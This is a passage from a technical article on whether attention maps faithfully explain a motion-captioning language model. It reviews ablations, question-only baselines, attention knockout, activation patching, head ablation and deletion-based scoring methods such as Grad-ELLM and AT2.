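Training also adds noise. Shortening the smoothing window from 7 frames to 5 raised accuracy on BABEL-QA by 4.3 points, more than twice the effect of removing the trajectory. The default settings tied for the lowest score of all the conversion settings tested, and the other nine average 69.4%. Against that average, the model without trajectory, at 64.9%, looks somewhat worse than it does against the default. Finding out how much of these differences is due to chance would take several training runs of each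 version.

Removing all the joint angles lowers the score by 10.5 points on BABEL-QA and 22.7 on HuMMan-QA, where the standard error of a single score is at most about 2 points. These drops are too large to be explained by sampling error, so the angles clearly contain information that the trajectory does not.

The three-angle version is harder to interpret. Its lead of 6.6 points on BABEL-QA is about twice the standard error of the difference, but it is also the best of six versions with different numbers of angles. Scores don't decline steadily as angles are added: they are 68.2% with five, 66.2% with ten and 69.2% with twenty. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the three-angle version filters out noise from still joints. That may be right, but the share of matched captions rises with every increase in the number of angles, from 54.7% with three to 58.4% with all 26. Some of the lines about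 still joints may help with captioning, as the line about the still left arm could in the waving clip.

Each row of the table appears to come from a separately trained model, so better statistics alone would not be enough to judge the map. Training without a trajectory would encourage a model to infer travel from the legs. A model trained with the trajectory may have used it directly and learned much less about the legs. The ablation shows whether the task requires the information, while the map is supposed to show what one model used. Testing that model requires editing its input without changing its weights.

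"No trajectory" also removes less than the name suggests, because the [Pelvis] block still reports turning.

A small drop in the overall score could also include a much larger drop on one type of question. The trajectory should matter most for questions about direction, and the scores that Endo and colleagues report for each type imply that only 72 of the 393 questions are about direction. If all seven lost answers were among those 72, accuracy on direction questions would have fallen by almost 10 points, while the overall score fell by 1.8.

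"Walking in place" may be another exception to the average. Bending legs suggest that someone is walking, but they are a poor guide to whether the person gets anywhere, which the trajectory does show. The red trajectory lines could therefore be essential in this clip, even if most walking captions would be the same without them. An edit can test this by making the forward position increase by 3 metres, changing the summary line to match, and leaving the legs as they are. If the map is faithful, "in place" should disappear from the caption. If it stays, the red on the trajectory was misleading.

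### Answering with no motion at all

A model can sometimes answer a question about a motion without using the motion. To find out how often, researchers can train a model on the questions and answers alone. Its score shows how well a model can do without any evidence about the body. An attention map would not explain an answer reached this way.

Endo and colleagues ran this baseline on BABEL-QA. They passed only the text of each question to CLIP, a model that turns text into vectors, and trained a small network to predict the answer. The network got 41.7% right. Among the models that also received the motion, two scored 35.5% and 35.7%, two scored 42.0% and 43.0%, and only their own system, NSPose, was clearly ahead at 57.8%.

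Endo and colleagues had tried to prevent this. People usually sit down before they stand up, so it is easy to guess what happened before someone stood up. They therefore removed questions until no answer made up 34% or more of the cases for a given combination of clue and question type, such as "stand up" and "which action". The baseline still beat 34%, perhaps because the rule as they describe it pools "before" and "after" questions, which have different likely answers. It did best on questions about the action between two others, where the text contains two clues, and answered 59.1% of those correctly.

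*IMoRe* (Li, Sugandhika and colleagues, 2025) repeats this baseline next to its own results of 60% to 64%. Its supplement also reports that Qwen-2.5-VL-3B, a vision-language model the team fine-tuned on videos of the moving skeletons, scored 42.5%, about the same as the baseline, which had no motion input. An attention map from that model might well have shown red on the correct limb. The similar scores don't prove that the model didn't use the skeletons, since it and the baseline may have answered different questions correctly, but its accuracy gives no reason to believe that the skeletons helped.

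Zhang and colleagues report no such baseline, and the earlier figure of 41.7% does not apply to their tests. They limited every question to ten options, whereas questions about actions originally had 20, so guessing is easier. Qwen2.5-7B has probably also learned more about which movements follow one another than a small network trained on 1,800 questions. The score without motion could therefore be higher than 41.7%, which would mean that less of the 66.7% for the full description is due to the motion it describes.

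There seems to be no published baseline of this kind for HuMMan-QA. Li and colleagues built the dataset from recordings of exercises, with labels that GPT-4o drafted and the team checked by hand. Exercise names can reveal a lot about the answer, as the question about the two lunges showed, but the 22.0% score with learned motion tokens suggests that the questions reveal less than this might imply.

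If so, most of the 67.4% that the model reached with trajectory alone must have come from the trajectory. Yet removing the trajectory from the full description did not lower the score on HuMMan-QA. This is what one would expect when two sources of information overlap, and it is why a drop of zero is poor evidence that a model ignores something. A baseline without motion would strengthen the argument. It would also take little compute, since training the question-answering adapter on full descriptions took about seven hours on one processor, and prompts without descriptions are much shorter.

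A related test keeps the existing adapter but swaps in the description of a different clip. The text is still the kind the model was trained on, but it is unrelated to the correct answer. If the answer stays the same when descriptions of many different clips are swapped in, the model is probably getting it from the question. The score can be lower than after training without motion, because a model that relies on the description will base its answer on the wrong clip. Training without motion measures how often the correct answer can be found from the question alone, while swapping descriptions measures how much the tuned model uses the description.

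In captioning, the instruction is the same for every clip, so a model can't guess the answer from the wording of a question. Without the description, a model that always picks the most probable word would write the same caption every time and match the right motion about once in 32 attempts. The tuned model's captions matched 58.4% of the time, so they must depend on the description. For question answering, it makes sense to draw maps mainly for questions that a model without the motion gets wrong, because correct answers to these are more likely to depend on something in the description.

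## Testing the map by changing the attention

One can also keep the text fixed, change the model's attention weights and see whether the output changes. If the model writes the same caption with very different weights, the original map is a doubtful explanation of why it wrote that caption. Researchers disagreed about tests of this kind in 2019, and people still cite both sides in debates about attention maps.

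### Different weights, same prediction

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested small models that classify texts or answer questions about them. Most used a BiLSTM, a network that reads a text in both directions and produces one vector per word. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of these vectors, and the model bases its prediction on that average.

"Attention is not Explanation" shuffled the attention weights for each text 100 times and kept everything else fixed. The prediction often hardly changed, even when the original weights were concentrated on a few words. One model gave a scathing film review a score of 0.01, where 0 is negative and 1 is positive, and its map highlighted the word "waste". Shuffling the weights typically changed that score by only 0.006.

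Jain and Wallace then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that left the prediction almost the same (within 0.01 for classification). For this review, the search moved the attention from "waste" to "was", and the score stayed at 0.01. On a scale from 0 for identical weights to about 0.69 for no overlap, many texts had alternative weights that scored close to 0.69. Jain and Wallace concluded that presenting "waste" as the reason for the prediction is misleading, since a map that highlights "was" fits the same prediction.

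The arithmetic of a weighted average shows how this can happen. Suppose one token has weight α and value vector v, and let r be the weighted average of all the other value vectors, with their weights scaled up to total 1. The output is αv + (1 − α)r. Removing the token leaves r, so the output changes by

α(r − v)

A token with a tiny weight can't change this output much, and neither can a token with a large weight if its vector is close to the average of the rest. In a BiLSTM, every vector contains some information from the whole text, so the vectors for "waste" and "was" in the same review may be quite similar.

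Jain and Wallace also suspected this mixing, and one of their comparisons supports them. They ranked words by how strongly the prediction responded to a small change in each one, and compared this with the ranking by attention weight. For film reviews, the rank correlation averaged 0.37 in the BiLSTM and about 0.65 in a simpler model that processes each word separately.

The results had one clear exception. When a patient's hospital notes indicated diabetes, shuffling the attention weights changed the prediction a lot, probably because a few words in the notes are enough to identify the diagnosis.

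### Weights that a trained model could produce

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that attention weights depend on the model that computes them. A model learns to produce its attention weights along with everything else, but Jain and Wallace had replaced them from outside, separately for each text. Nobody had shown that a single trained model could produce all the replacements. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation need not be the only possible one. They did find the weak correlations convincing.

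"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed several stricter tests. The simplest is to train the same model with all attention weights fixed at equal values. On two sets of news articles, this lowered F1, an accuracy score with a maximum of 1, by less than 0.01. Because learned attention hardly helped there, a map of it would explain little about the model's predictions, and the paper dropped both datasets.

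Another test gives the weights to a simpler model that processes each word without context. The table shows F1 scores for two medical tasks and two film review datasets, one of single sentences and one of full reviews.

| Model and attention weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Sentences | Full reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, learned | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| BiLSTM, equal | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
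| Word by word, equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word by word, learned | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Word by word, from the BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Word by word, from an adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The word-by-word model did better with the BiLSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself. This is good evidence that the BiLSTM's weights tend to mark informative words.

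The adversary in the last row is a BiLSTM that Wiegreffe and Pinter trained to copy the original model's predictions with different attention weights. Training minimised

(difference in predictions) − λ × (difference in weights)

so a larger λ favours more unusual weights. With λ = 0.001, the adversary scored 0.905 on full reviews, about the same as the original model, although its weights differed from the original's by 0.615 out of a possible 0.69. On diabetes, a similar difference in weights brought the score down from 0.775 to 0.690. A trained model can therefore sometimes predict equally well with a very different map, which is much of what Jain and Wallace had claimed. Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge this, though they say the earlier method exaggerated how easily it happens.

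They emphasized the adversary's poor results in the word-by-word model more, where its weights for full reviews did worse than equal weights. But those weights worked well in the adversary itself, presumably because its vector for an uninformative word could hold information from an informative one. The word-by-word test shows whether the highlighted words are informative on their own, but a map can pass it and still be wrong about what the original model relied on.

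Their remaining test is to train the same model with several random seeds and compare the maps. Across eight seeds, the weights stayed similar for the film-review sentences but varied widely for the records of patients without diabetes. The same test would be useful for the motion captioner. Zhang and colleagues needed about 20 hours on one graphics processor to train its adapter, so training five would take about 100 hours. If the five adapters produced the same caption but their maps showed different lines in red, nobody should treat any one map as the explanation. Similar maps would be only mildly reassuring, because all five adapters would start from the same Qwen2.5-7B model.

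### Removing the highest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested whether attention weights at least rank the inputs to the attention layer by importance. They set selected weights to zero, rescaled the rest to total 1 and reran the model's final step. Their models sorted questions by topic or predicted review ratings, with five or ten possible answers.

Removing the highest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one. But in the models that attended to whole sentences, for 84% to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the answer. Serrano and Smith suggest that several sentences often contain enough evidence on their own. For example, a question about sport may mention sport in more than one sentence.

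They therefore removed attention weights, starting with the highest, until the answer changed, and compared this with an order based on gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in each weight. In every model whose vectors included context, the gradient order changed the answer with fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. In models where each vector represented a single word, the attention order did about as well as the gradient order or better. This also suggests that mixing between words is a large part of the problem.

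The type of attention may also matter. In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) measured how much information each vector held about the model's output. Additive attention, which scores each word with a small network, was better at giving high weights to informative vectors than dot-product attention, the type Qwen2.5 uses. Their dot-product version was simplified, though, because their classifiers had no query. They also found that the order of the weights was unreliable when the weights were close together, so a reader should not make much of the difference between two similar shades of orange.

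All these experiments used small models, mostly classifiers that use one final weighted average to choose between a few answers. Qwen2.5-7B has many layers of attention and chooses each word from a large vocabulary. The 2019 results are a reason to test its maps, but they can't show whether those maps are faithful. Serrano and Smith warn that counting changed decisions works badly for language generation, where almost anything might change the next word. Comparing the log odds of "right" and "left" partly avoids this problem.

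### Pushing generative models towards function words

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tried a similar experiment on models that generate text. They suspected that articles, prepositions and punctuation marks help a model carry context forward. If so, increasing the attention to these tokens might help the model use distant text.

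To test this, they added a fixed bias to the attention score of every such token before softmax, in all heads and layers. With a bias of 2, average attention to these tokens rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B and 24% in LLaMA-1B.

| Model | Runs | Effect of the bias |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | No significant improvement |
| LLaMA-1B | 2 | No significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3B | 2 | Worse by up to 5.03 points |
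| OPT-1.3B | 5 | Up to 2.82 points better at short distances, up to 1.53 worse at longer ones |

The gains and losses in OPT-1.3B roughly cancelled out. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention is "largely descriptive rather than prescriptive", meaning it reflects a computation but doesn't drive it. They think function words matter because of the information their vectors hold, not because of how much attention they receive.

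The evidence is too limited for such a general conclusion. All four models are base models, trained only to continue text, and the largest has 3.2 billion parameters. The LLaMA-1B result comes from only two runs, so it is weak evidence of no effect, and Dangal and Shakya call the harm to LLaMA-3B preliminary. They confirmed the shift in attention only for tokens five positions back, although many of the results concern distances of 40 to 90 tokens. All heads received the same bias, which may have helped in some and hurt in others.

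The shift is also puzzlingly small. A bias of 2 multiplies a token's weight relative to unbiased tokens by e², or about 7.4. If function words held 40% of a head's attention, their share should have risen to about 83%. The increase was only 16% to 24%, which would fit a starting share of about 80%.

It is also unclear what the points in the table measure. Dangal and Shakya describe the effects as changes in "degradation", which they define earlier as the fall in attention with distance. If they mean the same thing here, the experiment shows how the bias changed the attention pattern, not whether the model predicted text better.

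For motion descriptions, the result is mainly a reason to be careful when interpreting colons and brackets that the map shows in red. The experiment did not test raising the attention to a content word such as "elbow".

### Making a figure jump higher

Changing the attention to a content word can have a large and predictable effect, at least in a different kind of model. *Pay Attention and Move Better* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2024) presents MotionCLR, which generates motion from text by turning random noise into a movement in ten steps. At each step, every frame of the movement attends to the words of the prompt.

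For the prompt "a person jumps", the frames in which the figure jumps have high weights on "jumps". A user can multiply all the weights on that word by a chosen factor:

A[:, i] ← A[:, i] × (1 + α)

Here A is the grid of weights, with a row for each frame, and i is the column for "jumps". A positive α makes the figure jump higher and a negative one makes it jump lower. At α = 1 the figure also jumps more often. The method can also correct errors. For the prompt "a person jumps four times", the model produced seven jumps. Chen and colleagues then set α to 0.15 in four chosen intervals and to −0.1 elsewhere, and the figure jumped four times.

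Researchers checked the timing on 19,492 captions by comparing the frames with the most attention to the verb with those in which the body moved fastest. The overlap was 74.3%, against 17.5% for a randomly chosen map. This is only a correlation, but another experiment changed the attention itself. The researchers replaced one verb in the prompt with another and copied over the attention map from the original motion. The parts of the movement that were supposed to stay the same shifted by 57.9 mm on average, compared with 201.5 mm when they replaced the verb without copying the map. The map therefore helps determine when an action happens.

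The evidence on jump height is mostly examples. In a study, 30 participants gave the stronger and weaker movements an average score of 3.95 for how well they met the request, compared with 3.80 for a system that follows written instructions such as "jump higher".

MotionCLR is consistent with the 2019 experiments. Jain and Wallace showed that some large changes to the weights leave the output unchanged, while MotionCLR shows that some changes alter it in a useful way. Both can be true of the same head. In the earlier example with values of 0 for "hip", 1 for "knee" and 2 for "elbow", moving weight from "knee" to the other two in equal parts left the output unchanged, but moving all of that weight to "elbow" would raise it.

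Attention is also an unusually good control in MotionCLR because the frames receive the prompt's content only through its attention weights, and few other words in a short prompt can convey jumping. A motion description, by contrast, has about 20 lines about a wave, so the model can often compensate when one line loses attention.

A control can also work by pushing a model outside its normal range. The MotionCLR formula multiplies a word's attention weights after softmax without rescaling the other words' weights, so a frame's weights can add up to more than 1. The model can then receive a larger contribution from "jumps" than ordinary attention could give it. That is fine for an animator who wants a higher jump, but explaining why the model produced the original jump requires knowing what the ordinary weights did.

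### Blocking attention to part of a description

The most direct test for the motion captioner is attention knockout, which stops certain tokens from attending to certain others. *From RAGs to rich parameters* (2024) describes setting the score between the two positions to minus infinity in every head of a layer. Softmax turns that score into a weight of exactly 0 and rescales the remaining weights to total 1.

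Blocking a word removes its information and also shifts its attention to the other words. In the three-word example from the start, blocking "elbow" would raise the weight on "knee" from 0.24 to 0.73. If the caption then changes, the cause may be the loss of "elbow" or the added weight on "knee".

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) used knockout to trace how models recall facts. In a prompt such as "The capital of France is", the method would block the last token from attending to "France". The experiment blocked five or nine neighbouring layers at a time. In GPT-2 and GPT-J, blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) repeated the experiment on prompts in several languages, with hand-marked words, and found the largest effects in layers 10 to 20. Nobody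 knows which layers matter for motion descriptions, so a test has to try them all. Marking the words is easier, because the headers already divide the text into blocks.

Suppose the question is how the model chose "right" in "a person waves with his right hand". The caption up to "his" stays fixed, and the outcome is the log odds of "right" against "left" at that position. A basic test would need these knockouts:

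| Tokens to restrict | Text to hide from them | What a large drop would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| "his" | Right-arm blocks | The model reads the side directly from these lines |
| "his" | Left-arm blocks | The still left arm matters, or its lines carry information about the right arm |
| Every token after the right-arm blocks | Right-arm blocks | The right-arm lines matter by some route |
| "his" | Random lines of the same total length | Blocking this much text is disruptive in itself |

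The third row is included because information can move between tokens before the model writes "his". *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) found that facts about a subject had already spread to later words in the prompt. If only the third knockout has an effect, the right arm matters, but information about the side reaches "his" through other tokens.

Each knockout should cover all the layers at once and then a few at a time. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), which studies how models choose between named options, blocks four consecutive layers and moves up two layers at a time, which gives 13 overlapping groups in Qwen2.5-7B. The paper also blocks other kinds of connection in the same layers as a control. Without this control, a drop might only mean that any disruption to those layers causes one. One can also restrict the knockout to a few heads, such as those that attend most to the right arm.

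The random lines are best drawn as 20 or more sets from the trajectory, trunk and legs, each with as many tokens as the right-arm blocks. If hiding the right arm lowers the log odds from 3.5 to 0.4 and none of the random sets lowers them below 3.2 (invented numbers), the number of hidden tokens does not explain the drop. The first token of the prompt should stay visible because it is probably the largest attention sink, and blocking it would shift a lot of attention to other text.

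However, this comparison partly guarantees a good result for the map. By the formula α(r − v), hiding lines that "his" hardly attends to can have little direct effect, whatever they contain, so pale lines will nearly always look unimportant in the first kind of knockout. A harder control would be to hide text that receives as much attention as the right arm but has no bearing on the side, if the prompt contains any.

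A small drop doesn't prove that attention is unimportant either. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) tested factual recall in Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a smaller relative of the captioner. Cutting off selected attention layers reduced performance by only 8.25%, compared with 83.55% for feed-forward layers. But a second test, which blocked one layer at a time, showed a substantial drop for the early attention layers. According to the paper, the second test is more reliable.

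Editing the text can produce a description of an impossible movement, and blocking attention avoids this. But the model was never trained with part of its attention missing, so blocking may still put it in an unusual internal state. The results can also be used as training data for a better map.

### Restoring activations from the original run

Blocking a connection shows whether the model can work without it. Activation patching tests whether a particular piece of the computation is enough to restore an answer. It involves copying activations, which are any vectors or numbers the model computes along the way, from one run of the model into another.

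For the wave, the first run uses the original description and the second uses an edited one that leads to "left". During the second run, a researcher replaces some activations with those from the first and checks whether "right" returns. The usual measure is

recovery = (patched − edited) / (original − edited)

where each term is the log odds of "right" against "left". If the original run gives 3.5, the edited run −3.1 and the patched run 2.2, recovery is 5.3/6.6, or 80%. (These numbers are invented too.)

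Patching can find information that has moved to another token. If restoring the vector at the [Left Shoulder] header brings back "right", that header was carrying information about the side, even though it contains the word "Left". Repeating the test at each layer shows where the information is as it moves through the model.

The two descriptions need the same number of tokens for their positions to line up. Mirroring the recording breaks this alignment, because the moving arm takes up more text than the still one and comes at a different place. Swapping the words "Left" and "Right" in the four arm blocks should keep the length the same, but leaves the blocks in the wrong order. One way to avoid these problems is to patch only the outputs of heads at "his", a position that exists in both runs however long the descriptions are.

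If the descriptions have equal length, one can also restore only the attention weights and leave the value vectors as they are in the edited run. This separates the effect of where the model attends from the effect of the information it gets there. Suppose "his" attends mostly to the moving arm in both runs. The weights are then nearly identical, so restoring them changes nothing, but restoring the value vectors brings back "right". The two attention maps would look the same even though the captions name opposite hands.

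A high recovery can be uninformative. For example, restoring the last layer's vector at "his" always gives 100%, because the model computes the next word from that vector. Patching also combines parts of two runs into a state that no real description would produce. As with blocking, the results need to be compared with those from random positions.

### Removing whole heads

An attention map averaged over heads counts all 784 heads equally, because each head's weights add up to 1. Head ablation tests whether the heads are equally important by replacing a head's output with zeros and measuring how much worse the model performs.

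In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) took an English-to-French translation model and removed the 96 heads that process the English text, one at a time. Only eight removals changed translation quality significantly, and four of those improved it. If the captioner is similar, much of the colour in an averaged map could come from heads whose removal would hardly affect the caption. High attention within such a head would be poor evidence that the caption depended on the highlighted text.

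But heads that can be removed one at a time with little effect can't all be removed together. Michel and colleagues could remove about 20% of the heads from the translation model, and 40% from BERT, before performance dropped noticeably, and removing more made it fall sharply. Performance depended most on the heads that connect the French output to the English text. Keeping only the best of the 16 heads in the last such layer lowered the model's quality score by 13.56 points, from 36.05. The captioner has no separate heads for connecting output to input, but its attention from caption to description does a similar job, so that attention may be less redundant than the attention within the description.

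Ablating every head of the captioner once would take about 15 minutes per clip, at 1.15 seconds per caption. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, warn that setting a head's output to zero can put a model in a state it never reaches in normal use. One remedy is to replace the output with its average over many different clips. They also describe backup heads, which become active only when another head is missing. If the caption survives the removal of a head that attended strongly to the right elbow, a backup may have taken over, and the removed head may still have supplied the information in the original run.

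## Scoring maps against deletions, and making better ones

Edits and knockouts test particular lines. To judge a whole map, or to compare two ways of drawing one, researchers usually calculate a single score for how well the map's colours match the effects of deletions. They can calculate this score in several ways, which can give conflicting results for the same map. Researchers with enough deletion results to score maps can also use them to make a better one.

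### Five blocks, three scores

Suppose the tuned captioner gives "right" a probability of 0.80 after "a person waves with his", and someone deletes five blocks of the description one at a time. The numbers here are invented.

| Block | Attention | Rank | Probability of "right" without it | Rank by drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [Right Elbow] | 0.30 | 1 | 0.50 | 2 |
| [Right Shoulder] | 0.25 | 2 | 0.40 | 1 |
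| Global Trajectory | 0.20 | 3 | 0.80 | 5 |
| [Left Elbow] | 0.15 | 4 | 0.65 | 3 |
| [Left Shoulder] | 0.10 | 5 | 0.75 | 4 |

Spearman's rank correlation compares the two orders:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of blocks and d is the difference between a block's two ranks. The differences are 1, 1, 2, 1 and 1, so their squares add up to 8 and ρ is 1 − 48/120, or 0.6. That sounds respectable, but 21 of the 120 possible orders of five blocks would match the deletions at least this well. A random order therefore has a 17.5% chance of reaching 0.6. With all 14 blocks of a description, chance would produce 0.6 only once or twice in 100 attempts.

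The correlation counts a mistake at the bottom of the ranking as heavily as one at the top. Comprehensiveness uses only the highest-scoring blocks and measures how far the probability falls when they are removed. If removing the two right-arm blocks lowers the probability of "right" from 0.80 to 0.20, comprehensiveness is 0.60. Sufficiency tests the same two blocks by keeping them and removing everything else. If "right" still has a probability of 0.70, the loss is only 0.10, and the two blocks are nearly enough. With these definitions, a good map has high comprehensiveness and a low sufficiency loss, though some papers rescale sufficiency so that higher is better.

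The top-k drop is comprehensiveness on a logarithmic scale:

top-k drop = log p(caption | full text) − log p(caption | text without the k highest-scoring parts)

For "right" and the two right-arm blocks, this is log(0.80/0.20), or about 1.4. The attention map ranks those two blocks in the wrong order, but that doesn't affect the top-2 drop because both are deleted together. Its worst mistake, ranking the trajectory third, would show up only at k = 3.

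### Random subsets

All these scores have trouble with the redundancy that makes single deletions misleading, but the linear datamodeling score handles it better. It uses many random subsets of the blocks, often keeping each block with probability 1/2. Each subset gets two numbers, the sum of the map's scores for the remaining blocks and the probability of the caption when the model runs on those blocks. The datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the sums and the probabilities. In the example above, the map's scores add up to 0.60 for [Right Shoulder], the trajectory and [Left Elbow] (0.25 + 0.20 + 0.15) and to 0.40 for [Right Elbow] and [Left Shoulder], so the map predicts that "right" will be more likely with the first subset. Running the model on both subsets tests this prediction.

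The same random subsets can produce scores as well as test them. *ContextCite* (2024) does this with a surrogate model, a simple formula that imitates the language model's response to deletions:

predicted response = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … 

Each v is 1 if that part of the text is visible to the model and 0 if it is hidden. The method fits the weights w to the observed responses, with a penalty that pushes small weights to zero, and uses the fitted weights as attribution scores.

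Of the two artificial models described earlier, one writes a phrase if either of two lines is present, and the other needs both. Deleting one line at a time gives each line a score of 0 in the first model and 1 in the second. A surrogate fitted to all four combinations gives each line 0.5 in both models. In the first model, for instance, line A scores 0.5 because the phrase always appears when A is present and appears half the time when A is absent, since line B is present in half of those cases.

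So the surrogate neither misses redundant lines nor counts the same result twice. But it can't distinguish the two models, because adding up scores can't express "either" or "both". This also limits the datamodeling score, which reaches only 0.82 for the first model even with the best pair of line scores, when the four combinations are equally common. A score below 1 may therefore mean that the map is wrong, or that the model combines its evidence in a way that one number per line can't describe.

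### A test that random colours nearly win

Comparing methods is harder when some maps highlight more of the text than others. *Grad-ELLM* (Huang and Chan, 2026) examined a test that treats each token's score as the probability of keeping it and blanks the rest. On film reviews, the scores from last-layer attention kept 17 words on average and random scores kept 80. The random scores did better on sufficiency (0.132 against 0.052), but they had an obvious advantage because they left the model more of each review.

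Huang and Chan raise every score to a power α, chosen so that each method keeps the same share of the text. Suppose four tokens have scores of 0.81, 0.36, 0.16 and 0.01, which keep 33.5% of the text on average. With α = 1/2 they become 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, which keep 50%. At each of 19 shares between 5% and 95%, Huang and Chan measured the change in the model's probabilities across its whole vocabulary, as a fraction of the change when the entire input is blank. They then took the area under the resulting curve. Higher is better on both of their measures. Comprehensiveness can exceed 1 because blanking part of a text sometimes changes the output more than blanking all of it.

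Huang and Chan ran the test on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with two datasets of film reviews, one of yes-or-no questions and two of open-ended writing. The model normally recalculates its attention after each change to the text, which could be called dynamic routing. A second version uses fixed routing, where the model reuses the attention weights from the original text, so blanking one token can't shift attention to another. They also ran a conventional deletion test on the three classification datasets, removing the highest-scoring tokens 5% at a time and recording how often the answer changed.

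| Test | Model | Last-layer attention | Random scores | Grad-ELLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency, dynamic | Llama | 0.278 | 0.379 | 0.401 |
| | Mistral | 0.307 | 0.333 | 0.383 |
| Comprehensiveness, dynamic | Llama | 0.430 | 1.078 | 1.115 |
| | Mistral | 0.354 | 0.548 | 0.491 |
| Sufficiency, fixed | Llama | 0.569 | 0.482 | 0.566 |
| | Mistral | 0.542 | 0.476 | 0.527 |
| Comprehensiveness, fixed | Llama | 0.516 | 0.466 | 0.500 |
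| | Mistral | 0.609 | 0.602 | 0.664 |
| Conventional deletion | Llama | 0.276 | 0.231 | 0.269 |
| | Mistral | 0.302 | 0.238 | 0.271 |

Last-layer attention does worse than random scores in both models with dynamic routing. It does better than random with fixed routing, though the difference is negligible for comprehensiveness in Mistral. It does clearly better than random in the conventional test, where its average for Mistral is the highest of all the methods tested.

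It is hard to judge attention from the first four rows, because random scores also beat nearly every other method there. In Llama, only Grad-ELLM, the method Huang and Chan propose, did better than random on either measure. Several established gradient methods did worse than random scores in these rows but better in the conventional test, so they do seem to contain some information about which tokens matter. Huang and Chan suggest that Mistral spreads importance over many tokens, so scattered damage disrupts it more than damage to a few. If so, their comprehensiveness measure partly rewards maps for spreading damage. They argue in an appendix that the measures don't simply favour dense maps, since random scores do poorly on them, but that argument fits the fixed-routing results much better than the main ones.

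Fixed routing favors attention, because removing a token with a tiny weight can have little direct effect on the output, as with knockouts. Some gradient methods still score higher than attention on average, which Huang and Chan take as evidence that some tokens with high attention have little effect on the output. But the differences are small. In Llama, the best sufficiency score was 0.584, compared with 0.569 for attention.

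Model size may also matter. In Llama-3.1-70B, last-layer attention had the highest sufficiency of any method (0.619, against 0.510 for random scores) and came second to Grad-ELLM on comprehensiveness. There is no such test of the motion captioner, and Zhang and colleagues combined all layers instead of using the last, so we can't tell from these results whether their two maps are better than random colours. The results do show that someone who reports a single faithfulness score could have reached the opposite conclusion with another protocol.

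### Adding the direction of the answer

Grad-ELLM combines attention weights with gradients. For each token i, it calculates

Hᵢ = max(0, λᵢ × (g · vᵢ))

where λᵢ is based on the attention to the token, vᵢ is its value vector and g is the gradient of the chosen word's score with respect to the head's output. Suppose a token about the right elbow has a weight of 0.3 and a value vector of (2, 0). If the gradient for "right" is (1, 0), the token scores 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. If the gradient for "left" is (−1, 0), the product is −0.6, which the formula turns into 0. "Right" and "left" therefore get different maps, although their attention weights are identical.

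This is an advantage for captions where the main question is left or right. But the formula discards negative contributions, so it misses lines that count against "left", which are part of the reason the model writes "right". Taking the gradient of the difference between the two words' scores would better match the log odds used in the edits and knockouts.

Grad-ELLM also replaces softmax with a gentler rescaling that gives the lowest match between query and key a 0 and the highest a 1. In the three-word example from the start, "elbow", "knee" and "person" would get 1, 0.5 and 0 instead of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The rescaling brings out tokens that resemble the most attended one, but the map no longer shows the weights the model used. In the conventional deletion test with Llama, the version with ordinary softmax did better, at 0.284 against 0.269.

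The comparison also favours Grad-ELLM because Huang and Chan tuned it for each dataset and model. They tried adding up 1, 4, 8, 16 or 32 layers and kept the number that scored best, whereas last-layer attention has no layer count to tune.

Value zeroing tests tokens more directly, by setting a token's value vector to zero and measuring how much the model's internal output vectors change. Repeating this for every token is slow. On film reviews with Llama, it took 45.2 seconds per review, compared with 0.32 for Grad-ELLM and 0.31 for attention. Value zeroing did worse than random scores in all the dynamic tests of the two smaller models but had the best average for Llama in the conventional deletion test, another sign of how much results depend on the choice of test.

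### One coefficient per head

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduces AT2, a method that learns from deletions how much weight to give each attention head instead of averaging all heads equally.

For each part of the text, AT2 first adds up the attention that a head gives to its tokens and averages this over the words of the output being explained. It does this separately for every head. The attribution score of a part is then

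score = θ₁a₁ + θ₂a₂ + … + θₕaₕ

where a₁ is the attention from the first head, θ₁ is that head's coefficient and h is the number of heads. Equal coefficients would give the ordinary average.

An example with two heads, again with invented numbers, shows what the coefficients can change. Head A attends mainly to the right arm, and head B attends mainly to the legs whatever the caption is about.

| Part of the text | Head A | Head B | Plain average | With θ = 1.8 and 0.1 |
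|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right arm | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.275 | 0.905 |
| Left arm | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.185 |
| Legs | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.325 | 0.150 |

The average puts the legs first and the learned coefficients put them last. The attention weights are the same in both maps.

AT2 learns the coefficients from ablations. Cohen-Wang and colleagues made 32 random ablations of each of 2,000 examples, hiding each token of the source text with probability 1/2. They hid tokens by blocking attention to them in all heads and layers, as in the knockouts described above. For each ablation, they recorded the probability of the model's original output and added up AT2's scores for the tokens that were still visible. Training adjusts the coefficients to maximize the correlation, within each example, between these sums and the logit of the probability, log(p/(1 − p)). It starts from equal coefficients, so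 any improvement over the plain average comes from what training learns about the heads from the ablations.

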